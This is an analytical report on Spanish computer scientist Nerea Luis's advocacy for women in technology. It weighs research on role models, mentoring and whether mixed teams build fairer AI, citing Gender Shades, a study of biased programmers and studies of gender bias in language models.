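# Nerea Luis's public advocacy for women in technology and artificial intelligence

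## Who Nerea Luis is and the gender gap she speaks about

Nerea Luis Mingueza is a Spanish computer scientist who works on artificial intelligence and explains it to the public. She earned her doctorate at the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid (UC3M), and while there she helped found T3chFest, a yearly technology conference on its Leganés campus. Since then she has directed an AI team in industry, co-founded a company and appeared often on Spanish television and radio. She has also taken part in efforts to bring more women into technology.

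The gender gap in computing is the difference between the shares of women and men who study the subject, work in it or lead in it. Spanish universities admit more women than men, yet women make up less than a quarter of those starting degrees in architecture and engineering. People who want to narrow the gap often propose making women engineers more visible as role models, finding mentors for younger women, and building AI in mixed teams. Luis's career relates most directly to visibility, because she is one of the women audiences see.

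### From planning research to television

*Informe individual de condecorados* (Casa Real, 2019), the Royal Household's notes on the people it decorated that June, describes Luis as a 28-year-old from Madrid who lived in Villaverde, a district in the south of the city. According to the notes, she became curious about technology and the internet at IES El Espinillo, a state secondary school, while she was drawing manga characters.

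At UC3M she worked on automated planning, the branch of AI in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. The task gets harder with several agents, such as a group of robots, because each has its own goals and their plans can clash. The research portal of Consorcio Madroño, a consortium of university libraries, lists a January 2019 article on merging such plans by Luis, Susana Fernández and Daniel Borrajo. Biographies differ on whether her doctorate is in artificial intelligence or computer science. *Nerea Luis*, a directory entry from Science Media Centre España, which supplies journalists with expert comment, gives computer science. The exact year of the degree is unclear, but she had it by about 2020, when UNO Magazine's contributor note *Nerea Luis* described her as a doctor and a data engineer at the technology company Sngular.

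She was still at Sngular in May 2022. Palacios Alonso (2022), in *Master Class by Nerea Luis Mingueza*, announced her as the speaker at two graduation ceremonies at another Madrid university, the Universidad Rey Juan Carlos, and described her as an AI engineer who led projects in machine learning, computer vision and responsible AI. She had left Sngular by the 2025 EuroPython conference, a European meeting for users of the Python programming language. EuroPython's *Nerea Luis* lists her as an independent consultant and a co-founder of Lumi Labs who previously directed Sngular's AI team. Another founder of Lumi Labs, Clara de Luna, is an audiovisual engineer with a master's degree in AI from UC3M. De Luna's speaker biography on pretalx, a platform for conference programmes, mentions consulting and training for companies that want to adopt AI.

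Her best-known public platform is probably *Órbita Laika*, a science programme on Spanish public television, where she has presented a section on new technology. She has also contributed to *Cuerpos Especiales*, a show on Europa FM radio, and she teaches at technical and business schools, according to 4YFN's *Nerea Luis Mingueza*, her speaker page for a start-up fair. Much of this work is about AI in general, not women in particular. Her EuroPython session covered the promises and awkward moments of generative AI. The headline of Magisnet's *Nerea Luis* (2026), a September interview with the education newspaper *Magisterio*, quotes her view that AI personalises learning but does not replace human contact.

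Her work on gender is among the reasons institutions have honoured her. In 2018 the Cotec Foundation, which promotes innovation in Spain, picked her for its network of one hundred experts, where Palacios Alonso gives her field as technology, talent and gender. She received the Order of Civil Merit on 19 June 2019, at a ceremony in the Royal Palace for the fifth anniversary of the king's proclamation. The Royal Household also decorated a beekeeper, a cheesemaker and a 107-year-old housewife that day, as examples of what ordinary citizens contribute. Its note on Luis praised her research and T3chFest, and described her as very active in initiatives, which it did not name, that promote the role of women in science and technology and make it visible.

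Luis then appeared on several lists of leaders, including a 2019 ranking of Spain's hundred leading women (in the newcomers' category) and Forbes Spain's 21 "changemakers" of 2020. These lists are good evidence of her reputation, but not of any effect on who studies computing, which the juries did not have to measure.

### The Women Techmakers scholarship

In 2016, Google named Luis a Women Techmakers Scholar, her first honour directly linked to the gender gap. Women Techmakers is Google's programme for women in technology. Google had awarded the scholarship since 2004, originally as the Anita Borg Memorial Scholarship, named after an American computer scientist who campaigned for equality in the field. Google told prospective applicants that the scholarship aimed to encourage women to excel in computing and become active leaders and role models.

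Google chose women from many countries who were studying computing. Applicants wrote essays, which two former scholars emphasized when they spoke to Google for the post. Alma Castillo, a 2015 scholar who had studied computer science and mathematics at the Autonomous University of Madrid, advised candidates to show who they were and to take their time. Amy Baldwin, a 2014 scholar from Arizona, thought the committee wanted to know about applicants' backgrounds and potential as well as their achievements. Baldwin almost did not apply because she was sure she was not good enough.

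The winners received money, a retreat with other scholars and a place in a lasting network. The money let Baldwin give up an off-campus job, which gave her time to finish her honours thesis. Castillo valued the people more, and still turned to friends from the retreat for advice and collaboration. Both women were working at Google when they gave these accounts, and the company had picked them to attract new applicants. Their accounts describe what the scholarship offered but are not evidence of how it turned out for other winners.

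Luis was in her mid-twenties when she won the Google award. Her public work had begun earlier, since T3chFest was already three years old. Google probably chose her because she was the sort of student it was looking for, one who organised events and spoke on stage before anyone paid her to.

Ten years later the Women Techmakers name was still in use in Madrid, by a local community that runs talks, workshops and networking sessions to make women in the city's technology sector more visible. Its largest recent event was a celebration of International Women's Day, postponed to 17 April 2026, which sold out in advance. Women Techmakers Madrid's *International Women's Day 2026* lists eight women as speakers, on subjects from front-end code to data platforms, and an hour of individual mentoring. Google's presence was limited to a "Built with AI" label and a workshop on its development tool Antigravity.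 The sponsors were Next Digital and Celonis, a software company that also provided the venue.

An active group in one city does not show whether Google still ran Women Techmakers internationally in 2026 or still awarded the scholarship, because the local community could continue under the name with its own sponsors.

T3chFest was one of the four partners of the April event and is also on the community's general list of partners. Luis was not among the speakers, the mentors or the community's organisers, and nothing about the partnership suggests that she arranged it.

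### T3chFest

According to Casa Real, Luis co-founded the T3chFest conference at the end of 2012, while Palacios Alonso puts the founding in 2013, the year of the earliest edition in the conference's archive. Both dates can be right if, as seems likely, a group of students planned the conference over the winter and first held it in 2013.

Student and alumni volunteers from UC3M still run it without profit, the university supports them, and students get in free (UC3M, 2024). Companies pay for stands, where they show their technology and look for recruits. In 2019, the two days of talks included bioprinted skin, quantum computers, fact-checking and film effects.

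Attendance has stayed at a similar level for years, though forecasts and counts have differed somewhat. UC3M (2023) reported that the organisers expected about 2,000 people at the first in-person edition after the pandemic, and T3chFest later reported more than 1,600. In her 2020 essay for UNO Magazine, Luis gave figures of over 2,000 participants and 90 talks. For March 2026, a local events newsletter, Qué Pasa en Madrid's *Mar 9-15 // AI Without Bullshit, T3ch Fest, LLM Agents, Tech Brunch* (2026), announced more than 70 talks and an expected audience of over 1,800. By then someone other than Luis had long been running the conference. Nerdearla (2026), a Latin American technology festival whose organisers spoke there, named Mario Montes as the conference's organiser for more than ten years.

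T3chFest finds its speakers through an open call. Anyone may propose a talk, at any level of difficulty, and the organisers choose the programme from the proposals. In their *Call for Talks*, they ask for talks on technological innovation, preferably inspiring ones, and say that no speaking experience is needed. They also aim to pay for speakers' travel, food and lodging. For 2024 they chose 60 people from 749 applicants, or about one in twelve, according to UC3M's *Alicia Pose Díez de la Lastra at T3chFest 2024*.

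None of these rules mentions women. T3chFest's code of conduct promises everyone a friendly and safe environment regardless of gender identity, disability, age, religion and other traits, and it sets no quota. However, UC3M (2019) announced a week before that year's conference that women would give 40 per cent of the talks, or about 33 of the 82, and that the figure was growing every year. The organisers also named diversity as one of the values they wanted to promote. Several of the women had prominent places in the programme, including Alicia Asín, the head of the Zaragoza technology company Libelium, who spoke on the Internet of Things.

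It is not clear how the organisers reached 40 per cent without a quota. Paying speakers' costs and welcoming beginners may help anyone who has not yet spoken on stage, and organisers can also ask women to apply. One year's share is also not enough to establish that the growth continued after 2019. T3chFest is best described as a general technology conference that gave women many chances to speak, rather than an initiative for women. This may even help Luis's advocacy, because women who explain quantum computing or cybersecurity there speak to a mixed audience that came for the technology.

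### The gap in Spanish figures

Forty per cent looks high compared with women's share of the students entering the field at university. Alianza STEAM's *STEM4Girls UC3M. Fomento de vocaciones tecnológicas en niñas y jóvenes*, which presents UC3M's entry for a 2022 education ministry prize, gives the clearest Spanish figures, taken from the rectors' conference, CRUE. Women made up 54.7 per cent of students entering a first degree and 73.8 per cent of those entering the health sciences. In architecture and engineering they were 23 per cent, so men outnumbered them by more than three to one.

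The 23 per cent figure counts entrants, so it does not show how many women finish. It also covers every branch of engineering together with architecture, and the share for computing alone could be much higher or lower. UC3M's staff wrote that these percentages had been consolidating over recent years, which suggests a stable pattern more than a rise, but they gave no earlier figures.

It is an even less reliable guide to the workforce. Official statistics usually define ICT specialists as people whose main job is to develop, run or maintain information and communication systems. Many of them graduated decades ago, some never took an engineering degree, and those who work on AI are a smaller group still. Each group has to be counted separately to tell whether its share of women is rising.

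Government statements describe the trend but don't give that count. In 2024 the minister for digital transformation, Óscar López, said the situation of women in technology was still far from equal and called the data bittersweet, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital. *Women Leading the Future* (2026), published by Plataforma ONE, a government site for entrepreneurs, was a little more hopeful. It described steady progress in women's participation across Europe's technology sector, but uneven progress in the areas where specialisation, funding and decisions are concentrated.

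The government has meanwhile put money into narrowing the gender gap in leadership. *El Gobierno de España destinará ocho millones de euros a proyectos* (2026), from the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, reports that López announced another eight million euros for digital businesses led by women, bringing the total since 2021 to 59 million. The money goes out as up to 282 loans averaging 150,000 euros. These figures measure the government's effort rather than results, and the loans go to women who already run a company.

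The gap between girls and boys appears much earlier. In Spain, 1 per cent of girls wanted to work in information and communication technology, against 7 per cent of boys, according to UC3M's prize entry, which credits the international TIMSS study of pupils. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the figures were 0.4 and 4.7 per cent. Spain's gap is wider in percentage points (6 against 4.3) but narrower as a ratio, since boys were about seven times as likely as girls to want such a job in Spain and nearly twelve times as likely across the OECD. Because the shares are so small, rounding can change these ratios considerably.

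UC3M's staff concluded that work on the problem has to start before university. T3chFest has done some of this earlier work through Ed Day, a day of talks and workshops that it ran in 2023 and 2024 for girls and boys in the last years of secondary school.

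## Visible women engineers, role models and mentoring

In *The Generation that Finished Learning Analogically but Started Doing Business Digitally*, a short essay mostly about leadership, Luis (2020) set out her views on role models and mentoring. The essay appeared in November 2020 in UNO, the magazine of LLYC, a communications consultancy that had put her in its ranking of future leaders that year. Early on, she tells readers that they will probably find it hard to picture a woman in technology as a typical leader. She argues that not every leader wears a suit or left school early for Silicon Valley, and that the public ought to see other kinds. She sees a leader as someone who gets the best out of each member of a team, combines their skills and helps them grow.

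In an essay, Luis gives mentoring much of the credit for the previous eight years of her career. Most of her mentors were women in technology or universities, and she wrote the essay partly to thank them, though she names none. She writes that role models also matter when a woman can see herself in them, because they help her recognise in time that she is a leader, which took Luis ten years.

Luis then claims, in the English edition of UNO Magazine, that recognising new leaders will "undoubtedly" encourage women to start businesses and will "eliminate gender inequalities once and for all". In the Portuguese edition, recognition will only help ("ajudará") to end them. If Luis wrote in Spanish, the stronger wording may be a translator's.

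Luis credits the internet with bringing her to technology. It let her build a website with its own community while she was at secondary school, and she thinks she would probably not have chosen this career without it. Unlike the story campaigners usually tell, her account mentions no woman engineer who gave her the idea. Role models appear later in the essay, when she is learning to think of herself as a leader.

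No later talk or interview by her on role models, mentoring or girls' choice of studies has been found, although she speaks in public so often that one may well exist. Palacios Alonso announced her 2022 graduation lectures without giving their subject. Her argument is therefore known only from a few paragraphs, and most of the argument below comes from other people.

### The argument for visibility

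The usual argument is that few women are visible as engineers, that girls judge whether a career is open to them partly by the people they see in it, and that making more women engineers visible would lead more girls to choose the field and more women to stay. Any of these claims could be true without the next. Girls might notice that most engineers are men but choose on other grounds, such as how much they like mathematics. Or they might enter because of someone they admired and leave because of how colleagues treated them.

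A role model can influence people she never meets. A girl who watches Luis on television may change her mind about engineering, and one broadcast can reach thousands of girls. A mentor can help only a few people at a time, because she has to know them and keep seeing them. Luis discusses both in the same paragraph, probably because the women who mentored her were also her role models.

### Who speaks about AI in the Spanish press

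There is good evidence that few of the people quoted on AI were women, at least in newspapers. Sainz de Baranda Andújar, Gai and Franco (2026), in *Mujeres que hablan sobre Inteligencia Artificial en la prensa digital española (2017-2021)*, searched the websites of El País, El Mundo, La Vanguardia and InfoLibre for items that mentioned artificial intelligence. They found 4,135 relevant items from 2017 to 2021, set aside the 38 per cent that cited no source, and recorded the gender and occupation of the people quoted in the rest. Women made up 23.59 per cent of those quoted. The abstract gives the number of sources as 4,132, while the methods and tables give 5,764, which fits the detailed counts, but the percentage is the same in both places.

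Women's share of the sources depended heavily on the topic. It was 75 per cent in items about gender bias, 28 per cent in those about education and culture, under 20 per cent in those about robotics or the economy, and 8 per cent in those about products. Readers could easily have concluded that women comment on the effects of AI built by men.

Sainz de Baranda Andújar and colleagues conclude that the media amplify the male dominance of the field, but this is less clear from their figures. From their counts, women were about 29 per cent of the researchers quoted in newspapers, 20 per cent of the company leaders and 17 per cent of the people introduced simply as experts. They also cite figures of 16 per cent for women's share of permanent academic staff working mainly on AI and 17 per cent for their share of ICT specialists in Europe. Women were therefore a rather larger share of the researchers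 quoted than of academic staff in AI. The comparison is rough, because AI was seldom the main subject of an item and many of the researchers must have worked on something else. Still, women are probably scarce in the press largely because they are scarce in the profession.

Journalists have some choice in whom they quote. Women made up 28 per cent of sources in items signed by women and 20 per cent in items signed by men. The researchers suspect that women reporters trust or know more women experts, but the study did not separate this from the possibility that they work for sections where there are more women to quote.

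It also stops in 2021, before ChatGPT made AI an everyday news subject, and leaves out television and radio, where Luis is best known. It therefore supports the claim that few women were visible, but only for one medium and one period, and it cannot show whether Luis and others have since changed that.

### Classroom visits

Researchers have tested whether seeing a woman engineer changes anyone's plans, mostly by sending women into schools. In *Girls in STEM*, González-Pérez, Mateos de Cabo and Sáinz (2020) studied 304 girls in Spain, aged 12 to 16, who heard women volunteers talk about their careers in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). The girls filled in questionnaires before and after the sessions. On average, they came to enjoy mathematics more, think it more important, expect to do better at it, be keener on STEM careers and agree less with gender stereotypes. The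 more a session went against the stereotype, the more closely a girl's expectation of doing well in mathematics was tied to her interest in a STEM career.

These results are encouraging but weak. The study had no comparison group of girls who weren't visited, so some of the change may come from wanting to please the visitors or from answering the same questions twice. The researchers also recorded what girls said they wanted soon after a talk, and a 13-year-old's plans could change over the following years.

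*How Effective Are Female Role Models in Steering Girls Towards STEM?* (Breda, Grenet, Monnet and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with about 20,000 pupils at secondary schools in the Paris region. Randomly chosen classes received a one-hour visit from one of 56 women with a scientific background, and the researchers then followed the pupils into higher education. Among girls in the final year of the science track, the share who enrolled in selective STEM programmes, where men are the majority, rose from 11 to 14.5 per cent.

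That is 3.5 more girls in every hundred, an increase of nearly a third, after one hour of class time. Few interventions in education achieve as much in so little time. But the gain came mainly from girls who were already strong in mathematics, and visits to pupils two years younger had no detectable effect on what they went on to study. The visits seem to have worked on girls who had good grades, had already chosen science and were about to decide what to do with it.

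Breda and colleagues also compared the 56 visitors and found that the most effective ones made scientific careers look attractive without dwelling on how few women work in them. This is awkward for anyone who campaigns on the gender gap in computing jobs, since talking about women's small share of the workforce may remind girls that they would be outnumbered. A woman who simply explains her work with enthusiasm, as Luis does in most of her public appearances, may do more good.

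Neither experiment tested television, though. The pupils met a woman in their classroom and could ask her questions. A television presenter reaches far more people, but many of them are adults or children far from choosing a degree, and the effect on each viewer could be much smaller. Luis's broadcasts have plausibly encouraged some girls towards engineering, but nobody appears to have measured this.

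### Mentoring

The best evidence on mentoring comes from an American trial with 150 women who were starting university and wanted to study engineering. Dennehy and Dasgupta (2017), in *Female Peer Mentors Early in College Increase Women's Positive Academic Experiences and Retention in Engineering*, randomly assigned each woman a female mentor, a male mentor or no mentor for her first year. The mentors were older engineering students. At the end of the year, all the women with a female mentor were still in engineering, compared with 89 per cent of those with no mentor and 82 per cent of those with a male mentor.

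The female mentors seem to have protected the students' confidence and sense of belonging, both of which fell in the other groups. Wu, Thiem and Dasgupta (2022), in *Female Peer Mentors Early in College Have Lasting Positive Impacts on Female Engineering Students*, followed the same women until a year after graduation. Those who had been given a female mentor were more likely to have found engineering internships and to have finished a STEM degree, and they reported greater well-being.

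Each group had about 50 women, all at one university, so a difference of 11 percentage points amounts to five or six students. I would not read much into the poor result for male mentors, which could easily be chance. The lasting benefit of a female mentor is harder to dismiss, because it showed up on several measures over several years.

Luis's experience fits this well. Most of the mentors she thanks were women, and she says they gave her a way of seeing herself, more than technical help. Her story cannot show that mentoring caused her success, because capable students who organise conferences also tend to attract mentors. The trial avoids that problem by assigning mentors at random.

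Spanish researchers have proposed much the same scheme. Macho Stadler (2022), in *Motivación y pertenencia*, republished an article by three academics at the Universidad CEU San Pablo, including Susana González Pérez, who also worked on the study of classroom visits. They put women's dropout rate from these degrees at 23 per cent above men's, and conducted 34 long interviews to find out why students leave engineering. Women doubted their ability even when their marks were better than men's. One recalled that when she asked questions about a joint project, the lecturer addressed every answer to her male partner. Among other remedies, the academics suggest a network in which women further on in the degree support first-year women.

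### Famous and ordinary role models

Some people who want more women in technology are wary of celebrated examples. Esade Do Better's *Women, girls, and technology*, an article from a Spanish business school, reports the views of Liliana Arroyo, a researcher there and former head of digital society in the Catalan government. Arroyo thinks that stories about heroines make the career look unattainable, and that women should be free to be regular or even "mediocre" technologists, as men are. She wants "zero-kilometre" role models, from a girl's own family, neighbourhood or university. In UOC's *It's essential that there are realistic female role models* (2020), Milagros Sáinz, who co-wrote the Spanish study of school visits, similarly asks for realistic examples as well as household names.

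To support her case, Arroyo claims, without giving a source, that 90 per cent of women who become engineers had a role model in their family or close surroundings. Even if the figure is right, a girl whose mother is an engineer also gets help with homework, inside knowledge of the profession and perhaps more money, so her mother's example may not be the reason she becomes an engineer.

Older psychological research gives her better support. Lockwood and Kunda (1997), in *Superstars and Me*, had accounting students read about a brilliant student in the final year of their own course. Afterwards, first-year students thought more highly of themselves, but fourth-year students did not, presumably because they had no time left to achieve as much. An outstanding person can therefore inspire people who believe they could still achieve similar success, which suggests that a role model's fame is less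 of a problem than success that seems out of reach.

Luis falls somewhere between the two kinds. She has a royal decoration and a television slot, but her schooling was ordinary. In Sngular's *Female talent in STEM careers*, an interviewee named Cristina lists her as a role model alongside Marie Curie, Ada Lovelace and the Spanish AI researcher Nuria Oliver. Sngular used to employ Luis, so the source is a friendly one, but the mention does show her serving as a nearer example than Curie.

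Her essay meets this objection fairly well. She rejects the young genius as the model of a leader, praises people who help their teams learn, and admits that it took her a decade to become confident. That could reassure a 22-year-old reader who feels unsure of herself.

Arroyo also argues that most programmes come too late, because gender roles set in at about six and interest in science at about eight. The French result suggests the opposite, since the visits changed choices only in the final year. Both could be right, because an hour's talk may sway a girl who is about to choose, but it probably takes years of good teaching and encouragement for more girls to reach that choice.

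### Who does the work, and who stays

Public appearances take time, and there are few women in the field to make them. If women are 17 per cent of specialists and give half the talks at a conference, each woman has to speak about five times as often as each man. Those hours come out of research, paid work or rest. The press figures do not suggest that a handful of women did all the work, since Nuria Oliver, the most quoted woman, appeared 19 times in a sample with more than 1,300 quotations from women. But besides interviews there are school visits, panels and mentoring, and Arroyo also asks women in technology to act as ambassadors for their profession.

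Luis thanks the women who mentored her but does not discuss this burden, or ask whether their employers gave them time for mentoring or counted it towards promotion. Organisers can spread the work, as the American trial did by using older students as mentors, and men can do more of it. Arroyo makes this last point when she says that recognising women's talent should not be left to other women.

The harder objection is that many women who enter technology later leave it. Arroyo's article cites a study by Girls Who Code, an American charity, and the consultancy Accenture, which found that half of women leave the sector by the age of 35. Without the figure for men, it is hard to say how much of this is particular to women. *IA sesgada, flirteos indeseados y síndrome de impostora entre retos de mujeres* (Baena, 2026), a report by the Spanish news agency EFE, does, however, list specific problems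 for women who work in technology, including unwanted flirting, impostor syndrome (feeling like a fraud despite one's achievements) and algorithms that favour male profiles.

A mentor can help a younger colleague with impostor syndrome, and might advise her on how to deal with a man who will not leave her alone. But the mentor cannot make him stop, which is a job for managers. Luis partly addresses the role of managers by describing a boss who develops everyone on the team and keeps egos out of it, which would give women more reason to stay. She does not discuss harassment, pay, promotion or childcare in the essay.

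### Her strongest claim

The evidence does not support the claim that recognising new leaders will end gender inequality. If classroom visits raised the number of women starting architecture and engineering degrees in Spain by nearly a third, as in the French experiment, and the number of men stayed the same, women's share of entrants would rise from 23 to about 28 per cent. This estimate is generous, because the French gain was in selective programmes and came mainly from girls who were good at mathematics.

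None of these experiments tested her prediction that recognition will lead more women to start businesses. The milder Portuguese wording is easier to defend, because meeting a woman scientist at the right moment leads some girls to choose a STEM degree, and having a female mentor in the first year of university helps women finish one.

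## Whether mixed teams build better AI systems

Campaigners often argue that the shortage of women in AI harms the technology's users as well as the women who miss out on the work. They say that teams of men tend to build systems that suit men, and that mixed teams would notice faults the men overlook. The argument is common in Spain and elsewhere, but Luis does not seem to have made it in any published statement.

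### What Luis has said

Luis's closest remarks are in the 2020 essay, where she praises leaders whose people grow "in a diverse environment" and thinks entrepreneurs should create things with a diverse and global audience in mind. She also writes that data can help people measure, and so make less biased decisions. She does not combine these remarks into a claim that mixed teams build fairer systems, or say which kind of diversity she means. It may well include women and men, but just before the passage on teams she describes colleagues in different cities and countries.

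She came closer to the subject at Sngular, which announced a partnership in February 2022 with Eticas, a firm that audits algorithms. Speaking for Sngular as its head of AI in the company's *Responsible AI* (2022), Luis says the two firms' joint method will use technical and legal experts to help clients comply with the law and get from a trial version to a working product faster. Her comment is about expertise and does not mention women.

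Gemma Galdón, the founder of Eticas, says much more about bias than Luis does in the same announcement. Galdón argues that engineers alone cannot build systems for hospitals, courts or schools, and that a team working on a medical algorithm needs a doctor. She compares the usual practice to asking plumbers to put up a whole building. Her argument supports mixing professions, because a doctor has training that the engineers lack. A woman engineer usually has much the same training as her male colleagues, so any advantage from including her must come from something other than training.

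### How a mixed team could help

Advocates usually argue that mixed teams build better AI systems because developers' own experience affects what they notice when they decide which data to use, whom to test the system on and what kind of user to picture. If women and men notice different things, a mixed team should catch more faults before release. In UN Women's *How AI reinforces gender bias* (2025), the data specialist Zinnya del Villar says that such teams reduce "blind spots". In IMD's *Why we should cherish women over 50*, a speaker from the picture agency Getty Images describes how this might work in practice. Half of the agency's data scientists are women, and the speaker thinks people draw on their own lives when they question a model's inputs and outputs.

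Few people dispute that developers' choices matter, but it is less certain that women and men notice different things. There is some good evidence from medicine that they do. In *Who Do We Invent For?* (2021), Koning, Samila and Ferguson analysed the text of American biomedical patents filed from 1976 to 2010 and found that all-female teams of inventors were 35 per cent more likely than all-male teams to work on women's health. However, inventors have some freedom to choose their problems. An engineer given a specification and a deadline has less, and may be unable to act on what she notices.

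*Las chicas perciben menos que los chicos los sesgos de género*, an article by Lourdes López Pérez published by Macho Stadler (2025), points the other way. Its headline result is that girls notice gender bias in AI less than boys do. This may not hold for engineers, since a woman who has spent ten years in a mostly male profession may have become quick to spot it. But an employer can't assume that a woman will detect bias against women just because she is a woman.

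### How an average hides a gap

Suppose a company tests a system on 800 men and 200 women, and the system makes mistakes for 2 per cent of the men and 12 per cent of the women. This is the kind of fault that advocates have in mind.

| Group | People tested | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 800 | 16 | 2% |
| Women | 200 | 24 | 12% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |

If the company wants an error rate below 5 per cent, the system passes, although women are a fifth of the users and experience three fifths of the errors. The overall rate can even improve while the relative gap widens. If engineers halve the men's error rate and leave the women's unchanged, the overall rate falls from 4 to 3.2 per cent, but the women's rate goes from six times the men's to twelve times.

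Someone has to ask for separate figures for women, and the test must include enough women for those figures to be reliable. With 200 women, a 12 per cent error rate is far too high to be due to chance in who took part. With only 20, the company would expect two or three errors at that rate, and about one time in thirteen it would see none.

A woman on the team might be the first to ask for separate figures for each group, though a man could ask too. If a checklist required those figures for every release, any team would have to report them. Mixed teams therefore matter most where there is no such checklist or where it lists the wrong groups.

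### Gender Shades

The best-known real case is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested face-analysis software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. The software guessed whether each face was a woman's or a man's. Microsoft's product was wrong for 6.3 per cent of the faces overall, but for 20.8 per cent of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. IBM's was wrong for 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women.

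Separate figures for women and men would have shown only part of this. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7 per cent for all women, but 20.8 per cent for darker-skinned women and 1.7 per cent for lighter-skinned women. A team with several white women and no black women might have tested the product on itself and found little wrong.

Joy Buolamwini's story supports the argument from experience. She is a black computer scientist who took up the subject after face-detection software failed to find her face until she put on a white mask. But her study did not record who had built the three products, so it can't show that a more mixed team would have done better.

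The follow-up study is at least as good an argument for outside testing as for mixed teams. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test after the companies had seen the first results and released new versions. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5 per cent at Microsoft, 4.1 at Megvii and 17 at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, had rates of 31.4 and 22.5 per cent. The publicly criticised companies had improved greatly in little more than a year, too short a time for any of them to have changed their workforce much.

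These figures are out of date. IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw its feature for predicting a person's gender.

### An experiment with programmers

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?*, tested the role of the programmer. They asked about 400 AI engineers to each write a program to predict people's math scores. The researchers randomly assigned each engineer either representative training data or a skewed sample. They also varied the engineers' incentives and gave some of them reminders about bias or technical advice on avoiding it. Then they checked about 8.2 million predictions against the real scores of about 20,000 people.

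Skewed data caused most of the bias. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working harder and responding more to incentives when they had it. The researchers found no evidence that women wrote less biased programs than men, or that doing better on a test of unconscious gender stereotypes predicted less biased programs.

This finding counts against the simplest version of the argument, that women build fairer AI because they are women. But the researchers also found that engineers from the same demographic group tended to make the same mistakes, so averaging the predictions of engineers from different groups made them more accurate. Mistakes cancel out more when they are less alike. If two programs have errors of the same typical size with a correlation of *r*, averaging their predictions leaves (1 + *r*)/2 of the error variance, which is 90 per cent when *r* is 0.8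 and 80 per cent when *r* is 0.6.

Averaging does not remove a bias that everyone shares. If a man's program and a woman's program both underrate women by five points, so does their average. Mixing engineers makes predictions more accurate, but not necessarily fairer.

The engineers in this experiment also worked alone. Advocates expect mixed teams to help because members can object to a colleague's choice of data or ask for separate error rates, and the experiment could not test this. Without a proper test, the claim about teams remains plausible but unproved. Such a test would assign engineers at random to mixed and single-sex teams, give every team the same flawed data and count how many flaws each team found.

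### Bias in language models

Newer research has mostly measured bias in language models, the systems behind chatbots, without recording who made them. In *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models in Long-Term Care* (2025), Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics had models summarise the care notes of 617 people, then changed the person's gender in the notes and ran them again. According to the consultancy Equal Experts, this produced 29,616 pairs of summaries. Google's Gemma used words such as "disabled" and "complex" significantly more often for men, and it more often omitted women's needs or described them in milder terms. A council that relied on such summaries could give a woman less help than a man in the same condition.

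Meta's Llama 3, which Rickman tested on the same notes, showed no such difference. Differences in training data or methods are at least as likely to explain this as a more mixed team at Meta, and the study contains no evidence that Meta's team was more mixed than Google's. Anyone with the notes and a computer could have used the same method to find the fault in Gemma.

Studies of AI bias in recruitment have reached conflicting results. For *Age and Gender Distortion in Online Images and Large Language Models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) had ChatGPT write nearly 40,000 CVs. It made the women younger and less experienced than the men, and it gave older men higher marks. But for *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 invented CVs with randomly assigned names, and women scored higher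 than men with the same qualifications. Black men scored lowest. These models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about the chatbots of late 2026. They suggest that a developer who checks only for bias against women could miss bias against other groups.

Companies also train models on the judgments of paid raters, and a mix of people has a more direct effect here. Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, asked raters of different genders, ages and ethnicities to judge 1,000 AI-generated images together with their prompts. The groups often disagreed about what was harmful. If all the raters come from one group, the model learns that group's opinion. Cristina Aranda, a co-founder of the Spanish association Mujeres Tech, told researchers at CNIO, Spain's national cancer research centre, that it was crucial for AI to learn from different kinds of people. A company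 can recruit a balanced group of raters in weeks, even if its engineers are nearly all men.

### Better data, audits and the law

One person in the industry told El Cronista, an Argentine business newspaper, that it does not matter whether programmers are men or women. In the same article, Ezequiel Glinsky of Microsoft Argentina disagreed and called diverse teams fundamental, but both attributed the biases in AI systems to society and the data.

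Galdón's example from banking supports the sceptics. Women were seldom the official heads of their households, she says in the Sngular announcement, so banks' old records contain fewer of them, and an algorithm that learns from those records rates women as riskier customers. A team of women would get the same result if they used the same records without examining them. Eticas looks for bias at up to 20 points, from the choice of data to the way staff use the results, and corrects it with artificial data or added rules. Galdón sells these audits, so she has an interest in recommending them, but the improvements after *Gender Shades* suggest that outside checks can work.

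Amazon's recruitment tool, an example of bias in Vicuña's *Artificial intelligence with perspective* (2025), shows that noticing a fault may not be enough. Reuters reported in 2018 that the tool had learned from ten years of CVs, mostly from men, and marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Amazon's engineers had discovered this by 2015. They made the program neutral towards particular terms but could not be sure that it would not discriminate in other ways, and the company eventually abandoned the project.

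Audits depend on people to commission them and decide which groups to compare, so most advocates want both audits and diverse teams. Del Villar puts diverse data first and diverse teams second, and the specialists in TecScience's *It is Mandatory for Women to Engage in AI to Mitigate Biases* call for testing and auditing as well as more women programmers. Spain's Instituto de las Mujeres, a government equality body, has supported work on audit methods. *Desarrollo de métodos de evaluación del sesgo de género en los chatbots*, by Carrillo Murcia and Vicente Ripoll, combines the study of how people think and behave with language-processing tools to measure gender bias in chatbots. This is close to the mix of professions Galdón recommends.

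Hiring is also slow. If women are 17 per cent of specialists and companies hire without regard to gender, about 39 per cent of five-person teams will have no women. Employers can compete for the women already in the field, but until more enter it, each woman one company hires is one fewer for the others.

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants, to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to prevent them. The Act leaves the makeup of development teams to voluntary codes of conduct. Article 95, in the text adopted in 2024, directs the EU's AI Office and the member states to help draw up these codes, which may cover "inclusive and diverse development teams" and harm to gender equality. The codes are supposed to have clear objectives and indicators, but the article sets no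 quota. Given the evidence, it seems sensible to require data checks but not diverse teams, because a regulator can easily count the women on a team but can't tell from that number how often the system fails.

### Equal opportunity

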